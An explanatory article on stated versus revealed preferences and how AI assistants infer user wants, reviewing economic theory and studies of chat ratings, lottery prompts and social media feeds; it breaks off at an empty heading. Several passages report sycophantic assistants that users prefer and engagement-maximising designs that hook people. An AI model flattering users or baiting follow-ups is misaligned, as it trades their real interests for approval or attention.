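# Stated and revealed preferences in AI systems that infer what users want

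## What are stated and revealed preferences, and where does an AI system find them?

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a setting, a survey answer or a passing remark. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices or other behaviour. Both terms come from economic research on markets and public policy, and they now matter to designers of AI systems that adapt to individual users. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini receives a person's instructions and a record of what that person does with its replies. Many assistants also have a memory, which carries information about the user from one conversation to later ones. From this material the system builds a user model, the set of claims about a person that it stores or forms and uses to adapt to them. Sometimes there is a divergence, meaning that a person's stated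 and revealed preferences on one matter point to different actions, and the assistant still has to reply.

### Inferring a preference from a choice

Early economists used utility, which they understood as an amount of pleasure, to explain what people buy. Nobody could measure it, and by the 1930s leading theorists relied instead on rankings of one bundle of goods over another. In a 1938 article, the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept but kept "vestigial traces" of it in their theory. He proposed to start again from choices alone, with no reference to mental states. Economists adopted his technique but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, they mostly did not follow him in leaving out mental states, and the prevailing view is still that a preference is something in a person's mind.

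The difference matters in practice to anyone building an assistant. If a choice is only evidence of a preference, behaviour can mislead, and a designer has to ask how far to trust it. That question does not arise if a preference simply is a pattern of choice, because behaviour then cannot misrepresent it.

If a person chooses A from a set of options that also contains B, then A is at least as good as B in that person's ranking. For a shopper, the set is whatever the budget covers. Someone who spends £10 on basket A when basket B would have cost £9 could have bought B instead. If *p* is the list of prices, B was affordable when *p·B ≤ p·A*. The shopper may have been indifferent between the two, so to conclude that she strictly prefers A, an observer must add the condition that she never picks B when A is also on offer.

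Economists call the resulting consistency rule the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses A when B is available, they should never choose B and reject A from a set that contains both. Someone whose choices break this rule cannot always be picking the best available option according to one fixed ranking.

All of this assumes that the person knew what the options were. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from retirement savings. In surveys, American workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. If a worker puts all her savings into that stock, her choice reflects both this mistaken belief and her taste for risk, and the choice alone does not separate the two. The options themselves can also convey information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays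 at a friend's house for tea instead of going home, but on the next visit leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor's choices violate the weak axiom, but they are sensible because the offer of cocaine gave the visitor new information about the friend.

The inference also assumes that people chose deliberately. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for new employees in their savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hiring. When they were enrolled unless they opted out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Treating enrollment as a revealed preference would imply that a large share of employees wanted to save under one default but not under the other.

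The remaining assumption is that tastes are stable, and a small calculation from the same paper shows how it fails. Suppose a task costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and suppose a person counts everything in the future at half its value. In advance, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the person plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. The person therefore has two sets of revealed preferences about the same task, one for decisions made in advance and one for decisions made on the spot.

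### Asking people directly

Some things have no market where people could reveal their preferences. For example, people may care about a stretch of coast they will never visit, but none of their purchases would show this. The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested in 1947 that researchers ask people what such things are worth to them, and Robert Davis carried out the first known study of this kind in 1963. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes the two common designs. In contingent valuation, respondents say whether they would vote for a proposed change at a given cost. In a discrete choice experiment, they choose between two or more alternatives that differ in several attributes, one of which may be the price.

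The method became publicly controversial after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Consultants for Exxon gathered evidence that such surveys could not reliably measure what people lose when a place they never use is harmed. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded by convening an expert panel, which issued guidelines in 1993. By 2011 researchers had produced at least 7,500 stated-preference studies, and their validity was still disputed.

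Survey designers want respondents to believe that their answers may affect a real decision, because people have no reason to answer a purely hypothetical question carefully. The same condition applies to AI systems, and a user who tells an assistant to keep its answers short easily meets it, since the next reply will be shorter. Johnston and colleagues treat the condition as necessary but not sufficient for truthful answers, and even a user with every reason to be truthful may describe their own wishes badly.

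### The signals a chat assistant receives

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues, divides the signals an assistant learns from during a task into explicit ones, such as corrections and ratings, and implicit ones, such as patterns of behaviour and the timing of responses. Explicit signals tend to be informative but scarce, so developers often turn to implicit ones. The table lists the main signals, with an alternative interpretation of each.

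| Signal | Kind of evidence | Example | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Stated | "Keep it short" | The user meant this reply only |
| Saved setting | Stated | A line in the assistant's preferences page | The user wrote it months ago and forgot it |
| Correction | Stated | "It should be vegan" | With other corrections, the answer was wrong and taste played no part |
| Follow-up question | Behavioural | "Why does that work?" | The reply left something out, or the topic turned out to be interesting |
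| Edit to a draft | Behavioural | The user deletes the greeting from an email | The recipient dislikes greetings |
| Abandoned reply | Behavioural | The user writes nothing further | The first line answered the question, or the phone rang |
| Return visit | Behavioural | The user comes back the next day | The first answer failed, or the employer pays for no other assistant |

The assistant can see instructions, corrections and follow-up questions in the conversation itself. Abandoned replies and return visits usually appear only in the operator's logs, and edits are visible only if the user makes them in a shared editor or pastes the new version back.

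Few of the behavioural signals fit the economists' template of a choice of A over B either. Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, comes close because it shows a user two replies from unnamed models and asks for a ranking. In ordinary use, the user sees only one reply. An edit to a draft is perhaps the best substitute, because the user had the original and made the effort to replace it. A user who asks a follow-up question has only rejected the option of stopping there, and may never have been offered the reply they would have liked best.

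A user's correction can express a personal preference or point out a fault in the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), collected critical remarks that users had made in real conversations with language models. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, which tells the assistant about the person rather than about a fault in the recipe. The researchers used a model to classify whether each remark held a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question, and it classified 47.9% of them that way. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. The remaining remarks are not all personal preferences, since some hold no usable lesson for anybody, but a system that stored every correction as a fact about the user would record many fixes to faulty answers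 as preferences.

Follow-up questions are even harder to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, using one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for information that the reply had left out. An ordinary follow-up does not count as feedback, so a request for more detail is a complaint only if the detail belonged in the first reply, and the wording can be the same either way. When two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, their agreement on the full set of categories was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it still leaves room for considerable disagreement between careful readers about what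 a user meant.

A thumbs-up is hard to classify as a stated or a revealed preference. Xu and colleagues group ratings with the explicit signals, and a rating does seem to be a way of saying something. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a spoken answer to "which do you prefer?" can be interpreted in two ways, as a report of what the person finds on looking inward or as one more piece of behaviour for an observer to explain. The same is true of a click. Taken as a report, it conveys only that the user approved of this reply. The reason might be the reply's length, tone or correctness, or relief at having an answer. Liu and colleagues studied typed praise and found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic on average than prompts picked at random. When they read those prompts, they saw users praising a model for not refusing an improper request.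 A careful system would therefore treat the user's approval of this reply as something the user said, but treat the idea that the user wants more replies like it as its own conclusion, which needs more support than one click.

### What the person would want on reflection

"What the user wants" can also mean an endorsed preference, which is what a person would want after informed reflection. This may differ from both what they say and what they do. Philosophers have described similar ideas for decades. Richard Arneson, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Beshears and colleagues draw a similar line for economic policy between revealed preferences and "normative" ones, which represent a person's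 actual interests. Normative preferences differ slightly from endorsed ones, because someone may reflect carefully and still endorse something that is bad for them.

Endorsed preferences are hard to identify. Nobody observes them, and there is no easy way to work them out from a person's present wishes and circumstances. If somebody else works them out, there is a risk of paternalism. A system that overrides both what a user says and what the user does, because it claims to know what they would want if they thought harder, can no longer be corrected by the user's words or behaviour. The concept is still hard to do without. When words and behaviour disagree, calling one of them mistaken requires a standard to compare it with, and the endorsed preference is the natural candidate.

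### A user who asks for brief answers

Suppose a user saves the setting "Keep answers brief". For the next three weeks the assistant replies in two or three sentences, and after most of the replies the user asks for the reason, an example or the exceptions. The setting is a reason to make the next reply short, but if we simply infer that people prefer what they choose, the follow-up questions are a reason to make it long, since the user could have stopped and chose to read on. There are at least five possible explanations for the user's behavior.

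1. The request was badly worded. The user was tired of preambles and closing summaries, and wrote "brief" when they meant "no padding". They never wanted the reasons left out, and the assistant can satisfy them by cutting the padding and keeping the substance.

2. The request holds only for some topics. The user wants one line on how many grams are in an ounce and several paragraphs on a tax question. What is missing is the preference's scope, the situations in which it holds. Xu and colleagues describe preferences about tone and manner as often stable across tasks, so a system built on that expectation might well apply the setting everywhere.

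3. The user has changed their mind. The setting was accurate on the day they saved it. Perhaps their taste has shifted, or perhaps they have learned that short answers leave out caveats they need, in which case a belief changed and the preference followed. Either way the setting is out of date.

4. Self-control failed. The user saved the setting to spend less time reading, and each evening curiosity wins. This has the same structure as the task that looks worthwhile in advance and unappealing on the day. People do restrain themselves by arranging their surroundings, and a setting can serve that purpose. If it does here, an assistant that adapts to the follow-up questions undoes the arrangement.

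5. The assistant's short answers were poor. The user wants brief replies that contain the main point, and has been getting brief replies that omit it. Asking for more was the only way to obtain it. The assistant should then write better short answers, and longer ones would be a mistake.

The user's history can help distinguish some of these explanations. Scope is likelier if the follow-up questions cluster around certain subjects, and a change of mind is likelier if they begin after a certain date. The other three can look almost the same in the history, with a short reply followed by a request for more, and several may be true at once. Failed self-control is probably the hardest to detect because the user may never mention regretting the longer answer. An assistant could ask, but the answer would be another stated preference, and its value depends on how well people can report what they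 want.

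## How accurately can people say what they want?

A user who tells an assistant "I care more about accuracy than style" may be wrong about how they judge replies. If they are, and the designer has the system treat the statement as true, the system will keep applying the mistake, and the user may never correct it because they believe it too. How much this matters depends on how often people are wrong about themselves and which kinds of statement they get wrong.

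### Do people know why they choose what they choose?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case for doubt in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

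Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people cannot observe the mental process behind a response, they report whatever cause seems plausible. They had students read a passage from a novel, and removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. However, 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen it predicted much the same effect. Both groups were apparently relying on the same common-sense theory about what moves a reader. Such theories are often right, so Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies cannot be used to estimate how often people misreport the causes of ordinary choices.

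More recent evidence suggests that people know their own preferences better than earlier work implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, using a table that listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two rental studies and 0.57 in a third study about films. Given a description of the rental studies, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

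Some of this accuracy could come from noticing one's own choices, which an outsider could do equally well. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The people who had made the choices still did better, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits reliably predicted who would be accurate, including how well people thought they knew themselves, so an assistant could not identify the accurate people by asking them how well they know themselves.

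The two sets of results may differ because the tasks were different. The home-seekers saw every attribute labeled and had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers had no reason to think about position. A user reading a chat reply is probably more like the shoppers, because the reply's features are not labeled.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied ratings of chat replies in a public dataset called PRISM. Before talking to any model, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. The researchers devised a text measure for each quality (for factuality, the density of numbers and capitalised words) and checked whether people who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to replies that scored well on it. The average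 effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

This could mean that people do not know what they want, or that counting numbers and capital letters is a poor way to measure factuality. The second explanation seems at least partly right. When the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' impressions of each model, people who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings, as expected, to the models that others perceived as strong on it.

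Reply length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. A reply one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, other things being equal. People's relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Adding such requests to a model that predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher improved its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, and the researchers' rules for spotting requests missed most of the indirect ones.

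People also understand general words differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. They also draw on sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. In their view, a preference is more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and when the question is worded differently, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what they do.

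### Hypothetical questions and unstated assumptions

People also answer differently when nothing is at stake. Economists compare what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real, and call the difference hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found an average bias of 21%, so someone who would really pay £10 says about £12. The bias was larger for expensive products and when researchers used indirect methods to work out what people would pay, which marketing researchers had generally assumed were more accurate.

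Other reviews give higher figures. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual value of 1.35 across 28 studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, found that hypothetical values averaged 3.2 times the actual ones. The two figures may differ partly because a few huge overstatements raise an average much more than a median, and Murphy and colleagues found a long tail of such overstatements. For everyday products, the best single estimate is probably an overstatement of about a fifth.

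A request for a shorter reply is hardly hypothetical, but a user who saves the setting "Always tell me when I'm wrong" has to imagine how a future correction will feel. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet in an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These were different people answering different questions, so the two findings do not prove that anyone said one thing and did another.

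A statement can also be sincere and accurate but incomplete, because people leave out what they take for granted. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had occurred to them. By the time the traveller notices the omission, the agent may have bought a non-refundable ticket.

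### A written prompt against 13 choices

Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, ran an online experiment with 267 American adults to measure how much people lose when they put their preferences into words. Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed sum against a chance of a larger one. Next, they wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could see their earlier choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Part of their pay depended on what the agents chose, which gave them a reason to write well. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without being told that these would be used to score the agents.

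For each subject, the researchers set up two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the subject's original 13 choices and the other received the prompt. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent with the prompt predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the subject predicted 65%. The table shows these results and some further comparisons.

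| Information about the subject | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt the subject wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, fed to a standard economic model in place of an AI agent | 75% |

An agent that saw only two choices between closely matched lotteries did about as well as one given the written prompt. Choices in which one lottery was plainly better helped less because they revealed little about the individual.

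To find out why the subjects' prompts did worse, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each subject's 13 choices and had it write a prompt under the same instructions. Agents using Claude's prompts reached 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for agents given the choices themselves. A written prompt can therefore convey the information in the choices, though the subjects' own prompts conveyed less of it. The researchers attribute this to difficulty in articulating preferences, but effort may also have contributed. The subjects' prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and a person may know how they choose without wanting to write about it at length. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents using its prompts reached 71%, no better than with the subjects' prompts.

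These are averages, and the results differed greatly between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (the figures are rounded). Choices had the greatest advantage for people whose decisions departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed prize *M* to an 80% chance of a larger prize *H*. If *u* is the value they place on a prize, and winning nothing is worth zero, the theory implies that *u(M) > 0.8u(H)*. If both chances are then divided by four, the person must choose between a 25% chance of *M* and a 20% chance of *H*. Dividing the inequality by four gives *0.25u(M) > 0.2u(H)*, so they should still prefer *M*, but many people switch to *H*.

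Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general kind for each subject. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. For subjects with no reversals, the two agents' accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which would be harder to put into words but would still appear in their choices.

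Most subjects could not tell which method served them better. Before making their new choices, they had each picked one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. People may still prefer to be asked. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 of the PRISM participants and found that they viewed systems that ask about preferences more favourably than systems that infer them. Designers have reason to respect that view, but it does not show that asking is more accurate.

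The researchers also gave agents both the prompt and the choices, and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that training explains the difference. In their view, Anthropic's method explicitly prioritises the goals a user states, while OpenAI's use of human ratings does not do so in the same way. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary the training method and the two models differ in many other respects. The percentages also come from different sets of conflicts, which made up 25% of cases for Claude and 28% for GPT-5.4.

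It is unclear how far the three-point advantage of choices over prompts would generalize. Seven of the 13 new questions were old ones with larger stakes or slightly altered figures, so the agent given the choices had already seen answers to very similar questions. The score also counts it as correct to match any choice the subject made by mistake. And lotteries are an unusually narrow topic, while a chat assistant gets many requests that resemble nothing in the user's history. For those, a written instruction may be more useful than a list of past choices.

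### Which emails do people want help with?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap between what people say they want and what they choose in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They showed 50 people who regularly handle email at work descriptions of requests to a project manager at a technology company. The 16 descriptions covered every combination of four features: whether the request was urgent, whether it took much effort to answer, whether the sender was important, and whether the task was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft, for a total of 750 comparisons. Participants then ranked the four features by importance.

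Participants ranked urgency first on average, but it had almost no correlation with the emails they chose, while the effort needed to reply had a correlation of 0.597. A simple rule that weighted the features according to participants' rankings correctly predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights taken from the choices themselves predicted 61.3%. Lai and colleagues conclude that stated preferences actively mislead designers, and that systems should learn from behaviour.

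This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants chose between written descriptions, and they had no real emails to answer and received no drafts. People make the same kind of choice in a discrete choice experiment, which economists class as a stated-preference method. The study therefore compares two kinds of stated answer, one about emails in general and the other about particular imaginary emails. The mismatch between them does not show which emails people would hand over to an assistant at work.

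The correlations also rest on only 16 data points, because the researchers combined the 750 comparisons into one score for each description. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of zero across 16 items is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. An overall correlation could also hide an effect of urgency. Participants were keener on help with urgent emails when the task was routine than when it was new. If urgency makes help more welcome for routine tasks and less welcome for new ones, the two effects would cancel out. The researchers' test for such interactions was not significant, but with so few descriptions it had little power to detect them.

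As a group, participants considered urgency and effort almost equally important, with mean ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The rule based on these rankings nevertheless gave urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%. Some of its poor performance may therefore come from how the researchers converted ranks into weights.

The most accurate rule also had an advantage, since its weights appear to come from the same comparisons it had to predict. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because a machine-learning model tested on comparisons held out from its training reached 60.5%, still significantly better than the rule based on rankings. But all of these differences are small. The 3.6-point gap in accuracy between the stated and behavioural weights is 27 comparisons out of 750, and always guessing the more common answer would have scored 55.2%.

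Lai and colleagues offer two explanations for why urgency features so prominently in people's accounts. One is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that sound respectable. Wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort. The other is that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember. In support, they note that urgency appeared in 20.3% of the reasons people gave while choosing, but in 66% of their accounts afterwards. These figures are hard to compare because each person gave 15 reasons while choosing. A rate of 20.3% is therefore about three mentions per person, and someone who had cited urgency three times could reasonably list it at the end. Social desirability remains plausible, but the study did not test it.

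### How large is the problem?

The evidence suggests that people's statements about what they want are useful but imperfect. In the lottery experiment, a short prompt improved predictions by six points over knowing nothing about the person, and 13 choices improved them by nine. The prompt thus provided about two-thirds of the benefit and took perhaps a minute or two to write. General statements, such as a ranking of four features or a rating of seven qualities, produced the weakest results. A designer has more reason to rely on "make this shorter" than on "I value concision". Most of these studies judge statements against choices, which can also misrepresent what a person wants.

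For some matters, such as a peanut allergy, a user's statement is much better evidence than their behaviour. Years of peanut-free recipes could reflect an allergy, a mild dislike or coincidence, and a single satay recipe wouldn't rule out an allergy, because it might have been for guests. A user with the allergy knows about it and knows that it is why they avoid peanuts, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect them to report it accurately.

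Hard limits are also difficult to infer from behaviour. If a user tells an assistant never to spend more than £200 without asking, and the assistant complies, it will make no purchases above £200. That record might equally mean that the user never wanted anything expensive. Behavioural evidence of the limit would appear only after the assistant broke it and the user objected.

What people say is also clearly a better guide than their past behavior when they have a new goal. Someone who decided yesterday to become a vegetarian may have a long history of asking for chicken recipes, which would mislead a system about what they want now. They may give up within a week, and their later requests would be good evidence of that. But on the first day, the only evidence of the new goal is what the user has said.

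## When does behaviour mislead about what a person wants?

People may respond to something because they want it, but also because it is in front of them, because they misjudge it, or because stopping takes more effort than carrying on. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who believe that life is priceless and still fail to wear a seatbelt. An economist who estimated the value of life from that omission would get a low figure, though the cause may have been inattention. The paper concludes that methods using observed choices are not automatically better than asking people.

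Operators of online services still rely mainly on behaviour to infer what users want. Much of the research on the consequences concerns social media feeds, where the only decision is what to show next. The evidence on chat assistants is newer, and much of it concerns ratings.

### A session that goes on too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

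Their model applies this to a person scrolling through a feed. Two parts of the person share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and it also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place. The model has four quantities:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
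- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. At first system 2 wants to be there. Because it loses interest with probability 1 − *q* after each item, this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v̄* − *W* more than the alternative. Once system 2 has had enough, the person still cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*, since the person gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases together gives:

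*expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

*expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps the person away and the session length is zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v̄* is 1.6, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. The person stays for five items on average, each worth 0.6 more than the alternative, for a total benefit of 3. Now the operator makes the content more addictive in the moment, or "moreish", which raises *p* to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The person stays for six items on average, but the benefit falls to 2 because the extra item is worth 1 less than the alternative. The operator sees only that sessions are 20% longer. The table compares this change with some others the operator might have made.

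| Change to the content | *v̄* | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Interest lasts longer | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| More moreish | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 2.0 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Much more moreish | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

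Three of these changes produce sessions of six items, but the user's benefit is 3.6, 2 or 4, so the changes can't be told apart by session length. An operator who kept raising *p* alone would see sessions lengthen from five items to eight, when the user gains nothing from visiting. With slightly more moreishness, the user would quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". The sudden departure would puzzle anyone who thought longer sessions meant the user was more satisfied.

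Appealing to impulse can be good for people, because content that holds their attention may also be more enjoyable on reflection, as in the row where *v̄* rises to 2. If value kept rising with moreishness at that rate, the benefit would peak at a *p* of 0.5, but sessions would keep getting longer until *p* reached about 0.87, when they would average over 11 items and bring no benefit. Longer sessions are therefore a sign of greater benefit only up to a point, and the operator cannot see where that point is.

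Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the operator cares only about the user's welfare, so the failure comes entirely from using session length to measure that welfare. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how moreish any real platform is. It also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts the average benefit of a visit. Someone who kept wrongly expecting a short session might return every day even though the visits left them worse off, and their return visits would then mislead the operator too.

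The same ambiguity arises with the user who asked for brief answers but kept asking follow-up questions. Those questions could reflect a high *q*, meaning the subject is still worth the user's time, or a high *p*, meaning each reply ends with something tempting. An assistant that ends every answer by offering another surprising fact would probably get more follow-ups in either case.

### What people say about the feeds their clicks produce

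*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking system gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicting what the user would engage with. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

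Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection was also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24), and participants said it made them feel worse about that side. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a chronological feed.

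Time spent and stated preference therefore conflicted for political tweets, though the gap was modest. For tweets in general, ranking by predicted engagement did no harm by the users' own account, and may have helped a little. The audit did not record what each participant clicked on, so we cannot tell from it how many participants engaged with tweets they said they did not want.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a new timeline for each person, using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These timelines contained less anger, hostility and partisanship than the algorithm's. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer and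 more politically agreeable feed, and some of them might not endorse that result if they saw it laid out.

This tilt may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had chosen about half of them, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from. The rating scale had only three points, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the timeline no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

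*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found a wider gap in a smaller study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they would like to see similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

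In interviews, participants chose posts from a set of 15 and ranked them to make an ideal news feed. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally attracted on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed significantly less than a random selection would (*d* = −0.67, a medium-sized difference), which suggests that participants tended to rank the most engaging posts lower or leave them out.

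The finding is striking, but it compares what 20 people thought a stranger ought to see with an engagement feed based on the reactions of Facebook users in general, so it does not measure a gap within any one person. Participants were curating for an imaginary user, whom they picked from a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a young conservative. The mock-feed result has a different weakness, which is that the researchers deliberately excluded people who showed no gap. They excluded only four people for this reason, and 34 others did show a gap, so it was common by the researchers' definition. However, that definition required only that someone react to low-quality news and then give similar posts one coin or none.

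Kim and colleagues also found that the curated feeds leaned left, as did the participants as a group, while the engagement feed leaned right. However, the curated feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas the simulated Twitter timeline had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Several participants said they wanted the imaginary user to see both sides. People may well choose more balanced news for somebody else than for themselves, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the different results.

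A feed full of worthy material can fail too. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) report that one of them once joined a DVD rental service and first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. That author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues argue that a recommendation helps only if the person takes it up, so a good system has to consider what else is competing for the person's attention. This suggests that an assistant should not treat every stated aspiration as something the person wants to do that evening.

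### Ratings of flattering replies

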